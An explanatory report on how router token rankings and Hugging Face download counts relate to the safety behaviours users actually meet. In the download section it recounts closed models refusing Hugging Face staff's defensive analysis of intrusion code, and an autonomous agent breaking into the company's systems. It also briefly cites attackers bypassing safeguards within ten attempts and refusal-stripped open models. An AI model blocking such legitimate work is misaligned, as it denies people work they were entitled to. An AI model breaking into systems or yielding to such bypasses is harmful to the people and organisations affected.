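# What Model Router and Download Statistics Reveal About the Safety Behaviors Users Meet

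## Where safety behavior comes from and what the public counts record

Safety behavior is what a deployed AI system does when a person sends it a harmful or sensitive request. The system may refuse (decline all or part of the request), answer with care, attach a warning, or comply. Developers and outside testers usually measure this behavior one model at a time by sending the model a fixed set of harmful requests and calculating the share of replies that give no harmful help. These tests don't measure how many people use the model, so observers often turn to public counts of how much text passes through a service that connects customers to many models, how often people download a model's files from a public repository, and how many other models people have built from it.

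Many refusals come from parts of an AI system that no ranking lists, so a model's refusal rate and its rank in the counts may not show how often users are refused. For example, a model might decline 97 in 100 harmful requests and rank high in the counts. Whether most people who ask an AI system for something harmful meet a refusal would still depend a good deal on where refusals come from.

### One request, from the person to the answer

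A user might ask a model for working code that exploits a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites, along with a file explaining how to run it. The request could come from a security engineer who needs to check that a repair works or from someone planning a break-in.

A chatbot's safety behavior comes first from the training of its language model, the program at its core. The model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers set by training. Developers train their models to decline certain requests, and some publish the standard they are training toward. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes its standard as the Model Spec. Under the October 2025 version, the model should follow instructions from users and developers except in specific categories that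 call for a refusal or a "safe completion", a reply that leaves out the dangerous part and helps with the rest (OpenAI, 2025).

Even with this trained layer, the response to a given request can vary. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that instructions carry different authority depending on whether they come from OpenAI, the developer who builds a product on the model, or the user. Hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, apply to everyone. Defaults change when someone asks, so the model should generally insult a user who wants it to for fun. The Spec is also partly a target. OpenAI usually writes it zero to three months ahead of its models' behavior, and acknowledges that training can lag behind it or teach something that contradicts it. A published refusal policy is therefore weak evidence of what any particular version does with the exploit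 request.

The next source of safety behavior is the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's message and the user normally never sees. Its effect can be large. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from the model's developer, Anthropic, reports tests of the same weights with and without a system prompt. Anthropic sent the model single harmful requests in seven languages across 16 areas of its usage policy, and counted a reply as harmless if it did not further the harm. Through the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, 94.67 percent of replies were harmless with no system prompt. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, 99.53 percent were harmless with a nearly final version of the site's system prompt. Failures fell from about one request in 19 to about one in 210.

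The models' ranking also changed. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored lower than the earlier Claude Opus 5, which scored 96.34 percent, but on claude.ai it scored higher, at 99.53 percent to Opus 5's 98.54. Anthropic graded the replies strictly, so some failed for giving too much practical detail even though they discouraged drug use. The absolute rates come from test prompts and don't measure rates in real traffic. The difference between the two settings is more useful, because each model's weights were the same in both.

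Neither column includes the filters that run in the live product. Many operators use a separate model, generally called a guard model, to screen prompts, answers, or both for harmful content. Anthropic calls its guard models classifiers. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set these classifiers to catch requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (the use of one model's answers to train a rival). Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, for an answer instead of being refused, and users received a notice of the switch. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. According to the same announcement, the switch applied to most requests in biology and chemistry, so a biologist would have met this safeguard far more often than the average user, and a novelist might never have met it.

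Operators also apply different safety rules to different accounts. Some rules depend on the user's age. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for ChatGPT users between 13 and 17. Other rules depend on vetting. OpenAI runs a program, now called Daybreak, that loosens cybersecurity safeguards for people and organizations whose identity and purpose it has checked. According to a help page that OpenAI updated in November 2026, an organization with the right approval can get fewer refusals from GPT-6.1 Terra, but only if its software sends the request through one particular API and includes a particular setting. Without that setting, or through OpenAI's other main API, the same customer gets the standard safeguards from the same model.

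Last, the app around the model adds its own features. Memory and custom instructions change the input the model receives with the exploit request, and monitoring can lead the operator to act against an account later. OpenAI states that its Spec covers "the model, not the entire product". Users may find it hard to tell which layer produced a result. OpenAI distinguishes refusals written by the model from system messages, which block, slow or reroute a request before the model finishes its answer. A test that calls the model without the app would detect only the refusals.

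Engineers call this stacking of safeguards defence-in-depth. If one fails, another may catch the request. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described it as a strategy developers were adopting across training, deployment and later monitoring. The same update cited tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Two people can therefore face the same safeguards and get different answers because one of them kept trying.

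### Configuration and exposure

A configuration is everything that determines the behavior a user encounters: the weights and their version, the company whose servers run them, the system prompt, the filters, and the account rules. People tend to refer only to the model, which is often not specific enough for discussing refusals, though it is fine for many other purposes.

The exploit request shows why. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how GPT-5.5 responds to it from two users. A user with an ordinary account gets either a notice that the chat was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk or a polite refusal, with an offer to write a version scanner or log-searching rules instead. A user whom OpenAI has vetted for defensive work gets the exploit, a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, and instructions. If the vetted user then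 asks for a test of the exploit against a live website, GPT-5.5 declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group under stronger verification, goes ahead. These examples show that whether GPT-5.5 refuses to write an exploit depends on the customer's level of access, but OpenAI chose them to explain its program, so they don't indicate how often each outcome occurs.

Names can also mislead by making one model look like two. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with identical weights. Fable is for the general public and has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users and has some of those safeguards relaxed. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next release, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Because OpenAI used one name for two sets of safeguards and Anthropic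 named each set separately, a ranking by name would group OpenAI's customers together and split Anthropic's, for reasons unrelated to what the customers can get the model to do.

Exposure is the share of users, or of requests of a given kind, that meet a particular safety behavior. The choice between the two matters because they can differ widely. A single company that runs an automated security scanner may send more exploit requests in an afternoon than thousands of curious individuals send in a year. If that company has vetted access, the share of requests that meet a refusal will be low even though the share of users who meet one is high.

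### Open weights, hosts and two kinds of router

All the examples so far concern closed models, whose developers keep the weights private and sell or give away access to the models. These developers can set or at least influence every layer. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models in November 2025, so they are serious alternatives for many uses.

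Copies of a model's weights keep the refusal behavior learned in training, at least until someone changes the weights. They do not include the rest of the stack, so whoever runs the model chooses the system prompt, whether to add a guard model, and what to require of account holders, if there are accounts. The operator may be a person with a laptop, but it is often a host, a company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it. Several hosts can offer the same open-weight model, and they do not have to make the same choices.

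People who run a model under the same name may not have the same weights. Quantization stores weights at lower numerical precision so that a model fits on cheaper hardware, and the compressed model is close but not identical to the original. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of the model repository Hugging Face, found a fivefold rise in quantization among the models people download. It also describes a new layer of intermediaries, organizations that compress, retrain or repackage other developers' models and redistribute them. A person who believes she is running a well-known developer's model may have an intermediary's version instead.

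The word "router" refers to two unrelated things. A routing platform, of which OpenRouter is the best known, gives programmers one interface to models from many developers and passes each request to the chosen model. It also generates usage statistics that outsiders can read. An in-product router chooses which of a company's own models will answer a message, so the user's choice of product, or even of model, may not determine which model replies. The launch version of Fable 5 did this in a narrow form by switching to Opus 4.8 on sensitive topics. In-product routing makes it harder to know which model a person's conversation reached.

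### Three public counts

The token count comes from routing platforms. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* order models by the total input and output tokens they process on the platform. OpenRouter states that the figures describe its own traffic rather than the whole market, and that token volume does not measure the number of requests or users.

The download count comes from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing open-weight models, and is a count of requests for a model's files. Closed models have no files to download, so the count does not measure their use. Longpre and colleagues consider downloads the most reliable measure of how widely people adopt open models, as long as repeats and automated traffic are removed first. Four of the paper's nine authors work at Hugging Face. They did not use OpenRouter's figures because its range of models and its user base are limited.

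A derivative is a model made from another by further training, merging, compression or repackaging. A base model's derivative count is evidence of what other developers chose to build on. Derivatives also complicate the download count, because a download of a derivative can be credited to the derivative or to its ancestor. Longpre and colleagues consider both methods valid and choose between them depending on the question.

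### The inference in five steps

To get from any of these counts to a statement about the refusals people meet, one has to accept a chain of five claims.

1. The count reflects use. Behind the tokens, downloads or derivatives, somebody is putting the model to work.
2. Use reflects people. A model with twice the use has something like twice the users, or at least the ratio is known.
3. The model's name fixes the version. Everyone in the count under that name is running the same weights.
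4. The version fixes the configuration. Those weights come with the same host, system prompt, filters and account rules wherever people meet them.
5. The configuration fixes the behavior. A refusal rate from a test of that configuration also holds for the requests that real users send, in the way they send them.

A mistake in the first two steps gives a model the wrong weight, because a program that downloads the same file every night can be mistaken for many users. A mistake in the other three steps assigns the wrong behavior to users, even if they were counted correctly. The two GPT-5.5 customers differ at step 4, and the attacker who succeeds within ten attempts matters at step 5. Fable 5.1 gives some idea of how large this second kind of error can be. Someone who knew exactly how many people used it, but not how they reached it, could not tell whether about 5 percent or about half a percent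 of their harmful requests would succeed, even before accounting for filters.

The counts and cases test different parts of the chain. OpenRouter's token rankings and Hugging Face's download figures mostly concern steps 1 and 2. Models derived from Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, test step 3, as do copies of open models that people have deliberately modified to remove refusals. Cases where many hosts serve the same model test step 4. Routing inside ChatGPT tests steps 3 and 4 together, because the name on the screen may not identify the model that answers. Step 5 applies whenever someone has measured refusals and wants to generalize the result to the public.

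## OpenRouter's token rankings

OpenRouter ranks AI models by how much text they process, but business reporters quote the ranking almost every week as evidence of which models people use. To infer from the ranking which refusals people meet, one also has to know how much text each person sends, what they ask for, and who never uses the platform.

### What OpenRouter counts

OpenRouter totals each model's prompt and reply tokens by day, and its weekly ranking covers the last seven complete days. Each variant of a model gets its own total. In the week to September 6, 2026, two dated releases of V4 Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, ranked fourth and fifth. Separate totals help with step 3 of the inference, the claim that a name fixes the version, because a tester can match results for one release to that release's traffic. The ranking does not show which host ran the model,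 and hosts can differ.

OpenRouter's totals exclude requests that a user or an app keeps private. OpenRouter's *Data API* guide, which describes the downloadable figures, says the excluded traffic includes private models and requests sent under zero-data-retention terms, which bar the host from storing them. A clinic or a law firm has good reasons to ask for such terms, so the ranking may miss a disproportionate share of sensitive requests. OpenRouter doesn't publish how much traffic it excludes.

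Token counts are also not directly comparable across providers, as OpenRouter warns. Each developer's software splits text into tokens in its own way, and OpenRouter uses the count each provider reports. If one model's software split a page into 1,200 tokens and another's split it into 1,000, the first model's count would be 20 percent higher for the same page.

OpenRouter's method note lists the ranking's limits. Besides those already mentioned, on market coverage and on counting requests or users, the ranking does not measure quality, accuracy, reasoning ability or spending. Some models are also wordier than others, so a higher total doesn't by itself mean that people prefer a model for a given task. The list does not mention safety behavior, but a token total does not show whether a reply helped or refused.

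### How large is the Chinese lead?

Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to November 22, 2026, about 29 times the 7.18 trillion of a year earlier. It also reports that Chinese models led for the 30th week in a row, with 111.16 trillion tokens to 19.21 trillion for US models.

The Chinese and American figures add up to 130.37 trillion tokens, which leaves about 38 percent of the week's total unassigned. They appear to cover only the nine most used models, six of them Chinese and three American. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026), an article on the state-run portal China.org.cn, names the American three as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Every other American model, including all of Google's, falls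 in the unassigned 38 percent, along with the less popular Chinese ones. If most of the text does go to Chinese models, the safeguards of Chinese developers, and of whoever hosts their open-weight models, might matter more than those of OpenAI or Anthropic.

Some reports give the same kind of figure without mentioning a cutoff. Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, attributed 86.74 trillion tokens to Chinese models and 18.97 trillion to US models in a week when the platform processed 172 trillion. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) has a similar gap for a week in September. The most recent figures, which explicitly cover only the top ten models, come from 央广网's *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026), a Chinese-language report on China National Radio's website.

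The number of unassigned tokens limits how wrong the headline can be. The last column below shows what the US total would be if they had all gone to American models.

| Week in 2026 | All tokens (trillions) | Chinese models, as reported | US models, as reported | Unassigned | Highest possible US total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 7–13 | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 35% | 65.8 |
| October 5–11 | 172 | 86.74 | 18.97 | 39% | 85.3 |
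| November 16–22 | 210 | 111.16 | 19.21 | 38% | 98.8 |
| November 30–December 6 | 235 | 135.43 | 21.26 | 33% | 99.6 |

The September figures do not prove a lead, but in the three later weeks Chinese models led no matter how the remaining tokens were divided. The size of that lead is much less certain. For the week to November 22, the reported ratio is 5.8 to 1, but the true ratio could be as low as 1.1 to 1.

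Including or excluding a single model can change the totals substantially. 刘's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* (2026), counted ten models and put the US total for November 23 to 29 at 18.27 trillion tokens, down 4.9 percent from the week before. EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026) put it at 13.94 trillion, down 27.43 percent. The lower figure equals the combined total of the two US models that 刘 ranks fifth and sixth, so EconoTimes apparently counted only the top nine and left out a US model in tenth place. Without that model, the ratio of Chinese to US tokens rises from 9.1 to 11.9.

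Shares that cover nearly all the traffic give a better estimate. 金融界's *中国AI大模型周调用量领跑全球 占据全球三分之二市场份额* (2026), a short item on a Chinese financial site, reports that Chinese models had 63.5 percent of tokens and US models 35.5 percent over the 28 days to July 26, a lead of 1.8 to 1. DeepSeek's traffic has soared since then, so the lead may have grown, but the cutoff probably explains much of the weekly ratios of six or more to one. A few Chinese models have very large totals, while much of the American traffic seems to be spread over models further down the rankings. The cutoff may even affect when the lead appears to have begun. A lead of thirty straight weeks to November 22 would have begun at the start of May, but 金融界 reports that Chinese models overtook US models in OpenRouter's overall shares in early June.

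Chinese models also lead among American companies on OpenRouter. 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a chart from a Chinese financial news site, shows these companies sending about 58 percent of their tokens to Chinese models, three times the share in mid-January. The shift toward open models also appears on AI Gateway, a routing platform run by the web-hosting company Vercel. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reported that open-weight models processed 56 percent of the platform's tokens in August 2026, their first month with a majority.

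### What people use the tokens for

Refusals depend on what people ask, which the ranking doesn't cover. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), whose authors work at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gives the fullest account of what people ask. It analyzes more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic up to November 2025. The platform now processes more than twice that many tokens in a single week, so the paper's percentages describe a much smaller and probably different population.

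The authors worked only from metadata, without seeing any prompts or replies: the time of each request, the model and host, the number of tokens, whether the model called an outside tool, and the customer's billing country. For topics, they used labels from OpenRouter, which had run a Google text classifier on a random sample of about 0.25 percent of prompts and replies, drawn from users who had agreed to it in return for lower prices. The labels are consistent only from May 2025 onward.

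The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. In a coding prompt of 20,000 tokens, that is roughly the first 1 percent, which will often be the app's standing instructions. The label may therefore describe the app better than what the user wanted. A request for exploit code near the end of a long prompt would count as programming. None of the study's categories marks a request as harmful, so the data can't be used to count the harmful requests each model receives, which is the number an exposure estimate needs most.

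With those limits, the study found two very large uses. Roleplay, which includes interactive stories, games and conversations with invented characters, made up about 52 percent of the tokens that open-weight models processed, and programming came second at 15 to 20 percent. Across all models, open and closed, programming rose from about 11 percent of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late November. Since the labels started in May, the 11 percent presumably describes late spring. The study also describes the same measure as a share of queries in one place and of token volume in another. These could differ widely, because programming requests were three to four times as long as general ones.

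Chinese open models had a different mix, with roleplay at about 33 percent and programming and technology together at 39 percent. The mix also varied widely by developer. Roleplay and casual chat often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's tokens, while programming and technology made up more than 80 percent of the tokens sent to Anthropic's Claude models. DeepSeek users on OpenRouter were more likely than Claude users to be writing fiction with a character who might be violent or sexual, so a refusal rate measured on one standard set of harmful prompts would be a poor guide to how often either developer's users were refused.

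The roleplay share also depends on how roleplay is defined. Aubakirova and colleagues count Google's "Adult" label as part of roleplay in the paper but list adult content as a separate category in the web edition. The label accounts for 15.4 percent of roleplay tokens across all models. Moving it out of roleplay could change the roleplay share by several percentage points, and adult content is the part of roleplay in which safeguards are most likely to come up.

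### Do lighter filters draw roleplay users to open models?

Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that roleplay users choose open models partly because these are "often less constrained by content filters". If so, the token counts would be evidence that people are moving away from safeguards, which would matter a lot for any estimate of exposure.

The trend fits the suggestion. In May 2025, closed models processed about 70 percent of roleplay tokens. By late 2025 their share had fallen to 42 percent, and that of open models from outside China had risen from 22 to 43 percent, which leaves about 15 percent for Chinese open models, up from 8. But the study has no data on models' filters, how often models refused, or why users switched. A constant difference in filters also can't explain a change over a few months unless something else changed too. Perhaps closed models became stricter, or users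 became more aware of the alternatives, but the study has no data on either.

Price is a serious rival explanation. Roleplay was among the cheapest uses per token and among the largest by volume, as one would expect of people who chat for hours and pay for it themselves. In the study's price table, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 cost an average of $1.94 per million tokens and DeepSeek's V3 0324 cost $0.39. Across all models, though, a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, which is some evidence that price isn't the whole explanation. But that average combines companies with hobbyists, whom the authors describe as very sensitive to cost.

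Developers had also begun to train open models specifically for dialogue and for keeping a character consistent, according to the paper. An app that offers roleplay to many customers can also move them all to a different model with one settings change, regardless of what they think of filters.

A fairer test would start from a date when a developer loosened or tightened its content policy without changing its prices. OpenRouter publishes weekly estimates of each leading model's roleplay tokens, so an analyst could compare the developer's model with similar ones before and after the change. Repeating the comparison for several policy changes would help separate the effect of filters from the effects of new releases and individual apps' decisions. Without such comparisons, the filter explanation is plausible but can't be confirmed from the data.

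### Tokens against people

In the study, the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to more than 6,000 in late 2025, and the average reply grew from about 150 tokens to 400. By late 2025, users and their software supplied roughly 94 percent of the tokens counted, and the models wrote the rest. A refusal therefore barely lowers the total. If a model turns down a 6,000-token prompt in 50 tokens, the request adds 6,050 tokens to the ranking, compared with 6,400 if the model gives a reply of average length.

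Coding prompts routinely exceeded 20,000 tokens. Programmers often use agents, programs that call a model repeatedly until a task is done, and an agent typically resends much of the earlier exchange with each call. One person can therefore add more tokens to the rankings than many other users combined.

Suppose a platform has 100 users. One is a programmer whose agent makes 200 requests a day at 20,000 tokens each. The other 99 users each make 20 chat requests a day at 1,500 tokens per request. The request counts are invented, but the 20,000 is the study's figure for coding prompts, and the 1,500 is close to its early average for all prompts. The programmer uses 200 × 20,000 = 4 million tokens a day, while the other users together use 99 × 20 × 1,500 = 2.97 million.

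| | Tokens a day | Share of tokens | Share of requests | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One programmer | 4.00 million | 57% | 9% | 1% |
| 99 chat users | 2.97 million | 43% | 91% | 99% |

If the programmer uses model A and everyone else uses model B, then A leads the ranking. Someone who took A's refusal rate as typical would be describing a rate that only 1 person in 100 meets. This result depends on the invented numbers. With 100 requests a day instead of 200, the programmer's share of tokens falls to 40 percent, and B leads. But the programmer is still 1 percent of users in both cases, and the token total doesn't show which case applies.

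OpenRouter's real traffic shows a milder form of the same effect. In the week to December 6, 2026, it handled 8.16 billion text requests, according to 央广网. Dividing the week's 235 trillion tokens by that number gives about 28,800 tokens per request, more than five times the average the study found in late 2025. Typical traffic now looks like coding or other agent work. The Chinese lead disappeared when 央广网 ranked developers by requests instead of tokens, with four American developers together at 46.9 percent and four Chinese developers at 43.9 percent. Two DeepSeek models alone processed 42.2 percent of the tokens, but all of DeepSeek's models together received 30.6 percent of the requests.

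Ranking by spending gives a third order. Writing code to a specification is the platform's largest spending category, at 16.2 percent of the total. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 received 22 percent of the spending in that category in November, while the leading Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, received 10.1 percent.

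For refusals, the request count is the most useful of these measures, since a model refuses one request at a time. But it doesn't show how many people use a model, because the programmer in the example makes ten times as many requests as anyone else. OpenRouter does not publish the number of users per model, though it releases some data that could partly make up for this. Analysts can filter the token totals by request length, which would roughly separate short chats from long agent sessions. The *Data API* guide also describes a sampled dataset that gives each task's share of both requests and tokens.

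### Who is missing

According to Yicai Global, OpenRouter's data exclude developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, models that companies run on their own premises, consumer apps and web products. Most people who have talked to a chatbot have done so through a consumer app or web product, and the ranking includes no conversations from the ChatGPT app or claude.ai.

The people the rankings omit, those who use a developer's own app, also get the developer's system prompt and filters, while a programmer who calls a model through OpenRouter usually supplies the system prompt. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmful replies far more often without a system prompt than with the one from claude.ai. If other models behave similarly, OpenRouter's customers meet weaker safeguards than the much larger public that uses the apps.

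The rankings also leave out local use, which probably biases them in the opposite direction. Anyone with a decent laptop can run a small open-weight model with free software, and it will have no guard model unless the user adds one. In *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, the company Mozilla.ai objected to the study's finding that small models, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters, were losing ground. It argued that small models are built to run on ordinary computers, so data from a service that only handles requests to hosted models will miss much of their use. Mozilla.ai has an interest in the matter because the same post promotes its own tool for tracking local use, and the post doesn't estimate how large that use is.

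The objection is sound, but Aubakirova and colleagues had already conceded it. They wrote that small models are the ones people most often run themselves, that total use of small models may well have grown while their share on OpenRouter fell, and that readers should take the findings as observations of one platform. In their introduction, however, they call the traffic "a representative cross-section" of how people use language models, while in their limitations section they call it a partial view that leaves out enterprise use and local deployments. The second description is better supported. English made up 83 percent of the tokens and simplified Chinese less than 5 percent, so the millions of people who use Chinese models in Chinese must mostly do so elsewhere.

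### Free launches, previews and large apps

A model can also climb the ranking simply because it is free, even if users have no lasting preference for it. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave away access to its models for a time, and Aubakirova and colleagues left xAI out of one chart and excluded free launch traffic from another comparison. The giveaway also seems to have changed who was using the models. For most of the year, programming often made up more than 80 percent of xAI's tokens. In late November, when several consumer apps offered an xAI model for free, the shares of roleplay, technology and academic topics rose noticeably. Aubakirova and colleagues think many non-developers had started using the model. A refusal rate weighted by xAI's traffic would have reflected different users from one month to the next, even if the model had stayed the same.

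Free variants were still prominent in September 2026. In the week to September 6, the free variant of MiniMax M3 ranked sixth on OpenRouter with 5.02 trillion tokens, and the free variant of Nemotron 3 Ultra ranked eighth with 3.64 trillion. Together they made up about 11 percent of the top ten's tokens. People using free variants encounter the model's refusals like anyone else, but free access also attracts bulk jobs and casual experiments that nobody would pay for, and the traffic may disappear when the offer ends. Because OpenRouter ranks free variants separately, readers can exclude them, but they can't do the same for traffic that comes from a discount on the standard variant.

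Preview models are a different problem because developers may still be changing them, and further training can change what they refuse. Tencent's Hy4 preview was the top model in the same week, with 14.7 trillion tokens, up 379 percent on the week before. In October, Chu reported two previews in the top five, Hy4 and Step 5, a model from the Shanghai company StepFun. Tencent introduced Hy4 Flash on November 16, and two weeks later it ranked second, with 26.6 trillion tokens. A safety test of Hy4 Flash would not necessarily show how the preview behaved in September, when it was the most used model on the platform.

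A few large apps can account for a lot of traffic. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* page also lists apps by tokens. One undated copy shows 268 billion for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, 223 billion for Strix, a tool that looks for security holes by attacking software, and 222 billion for the agent OpenClaw. The copy does not state the period these figures cover, so they can't be converted into shares of traffic. If Strix's developer or users switched to another model, that model's count of apparently harmful requests could jump even if the public was asking for the same things as before.

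Some swings in the ranking are easier to explain by large automated workloads than by individual choices. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017 rose from 65 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22 to 100 trillion the next week, then fell to 85.9 trillion. The one-week increase was nearly five times the weekly total for all models on OpenRouter a year earlier. The published data do not identify the customers responsible.

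### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

An interruption in supply could show how well the ranking tracks changes in what people can use. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. For those 19 days, nobody should have been able to encounter the two models' safeguards through any public service.

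OpenRouter publishes the data needed for this check. It offers daily totals for the 50 most used models from January 2025 onward, and both Anthropic models should disappear from the series on June 12 if they had been in the top 50 until then. No analyst seems to have published the result, and the weekly press figures are too coarse to replace it. The models were available again by the first week of July, when the Chinese share among American companies briefly reached 63 percent according to 华尔街见闻, so that peak may not reflect customers leaving Anthropic. The overall Chinese lead had also begun before the withdrawal.

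A gap in the daily series would confirm that a model's absence shows up in the ranking. It would be harder to find out which models its users switched to, because OpenRouter's public data do not link one day's customers to the next. A rise in another model's tokens could also come from new customers, a different tokenizer, or an agent that needed more attempts to finish the same work. OpenRouter itself could follow the accounts that had used the two models to see which models they switched to and whether those were more or less likely to refuse.

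## Hugging Face download counts

OpenRouter's token rankings leave out people who run models on their own computers and companies that run them on their own servers. Both groups usually get the weights from Hugging Face, where every model has a repository, a page that holds its files and shows a download count. The count covers much of what the rankings miss, but it measures only requests for files, so it doesn't show whether a downloaded model goes unused or serves a million people.

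### What counts as a download

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the company counts only requests for certain "query files". It does this because a large model's weights can fill dozens of files, and the developer may publish the same weights in several formats. If every file counted, one person who fetched one model could add dozens of downloads.

The usual query file is config.json, a short text file that describes the model's structure. A program normally requests this file when it loads a model, and Hugging Face's server adds one to the download count. The program also requests the weights, but that does not change the count. It saves the files in a local disk cache and can load them from there next time.

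Hugging Face can count a request as a download even if it transfers no file. It counts both GET requests, which fetch a file, and HEAD requests, which fetch only details about the file, such as its size. A program may send a HEAD request to check whether its saved copy is still current, so a computer that already has the model can add to the download count.

Hugging Face counts downloads differently for some software libraries and file formats. For models built with NeMo, an Nvidia toolkit, it counts requests for any file that ends in .nemo. It also counts every request for a GGUF file, a format that packs a whole model into one file, usually quantized so that it runs on an ordinary computer. If a repository offers the same model at ten levels of compression, each in its own GGUF file, copying the whole repository adds ten downloads. Hugging Face says most people pick just one file, which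 adds one download.

In June 2026 a contributor to Hugging Face's forum summarized the same rules in the thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*. The company's *Publisher Analytics* guide confirms that the public figures do not combine repeat requests from the same user. Hugging Face counts dataset downloads more strictly. Its *Datasets Download Stats* page says that all the files one IP address fetches from a dataset within five minutes count as a single download.

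Organizations on a costly corporate plan can buy logs of individual requests for their own models. Each entry lists the request type (GET or HEAD), the country, and a scrambled identifier in place of the account or internet address, so a publisher could count its different users. Organizations on the ordinary team and enterprise plans get daily download figures for their own models, which include repeat requests. The public sees each model's total downloads for the past 30 days and for all time.

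### A test pipeline and a million users

Programmers often set up automated tests that run on a machine with an empty cache whenever someone changes the code. If the software uses a language model, each test may download the model again. Suppose one project's tests download a model 1,000 times a day, while a company downloads the same model once, copies it to its own servers, and uses it to run a chatbot that attracts a million users.

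| | Public count after 30 days | Count with one download per user per day | People who talk to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pipeline | 30,000 | 30 | 0 |
| Company with a chatbot | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

The pipeline's public download count is 30,000 times the company's, but no person ever receives a refusal from the copies it downloads. Removing repeat downloads within a day reduces the ratio to 30 to 1. Better cleaning wouldn't add the company's million users to the count, because they send their messages to the company and never contact Hugging Face.

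A reader of Interconnects, a publication that tracks open models, raised the same problem, arguing that a cloud provider's single download of Moonshot's Kimi K2 could represent far more use than thousands of hobbyists trying out a small Qwen model. The reply was that downloads are imperfect but among the best measures available.

Download counts don't show when a refusal leads someone to change models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) describes such a case among Hugging Face's own staff, who wanted to analyze code they had captured when an autonomous agent broke into the company's systems. They first tried leading closed models, but the safeguards blocked the work, so they finished it with a quantized copy of the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines. An exposure estimate should include this kind of switch, but the download count would show at most an ordinary request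 for GLM-5.2.

Automated requests probably make up a large part of the real totals. The most downloaded model on the site is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that search software can compare. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* reports 255.4 million downloads for it on July 9, 2026, apparently over the previous 30 days. That is about 8.5 million a day. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025, according to its *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026). Unless most of those users downloaded the model every day, nearly all of its downloads were automated.

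Embedding models don't write replies, so they can't refuse requests. Longpre and colleagues studied a sample of heavily downloaded models and found that models that generate text received only about 22 percent of the downloads. The rest went mostly to models that produce images or encode text and images for other software. Total download counts therefore mostly reflect models that don't hold conversations.

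### How researchers clean the counts

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025, which let them count at most one download of a model per user per day. They dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads in total, which cut the number of models from 1.88 million to 851,000 but removed only 2.4 percent of the downloads.

The main rankings exclude downloads of models more than a year old. Old models can collect downloads for years because nobody has changed the software that requests them. The paper's example is vLLM, a program that companies use to run language models on servers. Its automated tests fetch OPT-125M, a small Meta model from 2022 that hardly anyone uses for anything else.

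In a later version of the paper, which they submitted to a journal, Longpre and colleagues repeated the analysis with a six-month age limit and with no limit. In both cases, downloads first spread across more developers and then became more concentrated in 2025, as in the main results. Without a limit, older embedding and image-recognition models made up a visibly larger share of downloads.

The daily rule seems to lower download counts a great deal. After removing repeats, the researchers counted 2.2 billion downloads for 851,000 models over five years. Friedman's figures imply about 2.8 billion public downloads for just 3,000 models, apparently in a single month. Hugging Face's growth since 2025 explains some of the difference, and repeat requests probably explain much of the rest.

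For *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) instead chose the models first. They tracked about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT, excluding embedding models and image generators. By their count, people and programs had downloaded Qwen models 942.1 million times by March 2026 and Meta's Llama models 476.0 million times. Qwen had passed Llama only in September 2025, when the totals were 325.4 million and 323.7 million downloads.

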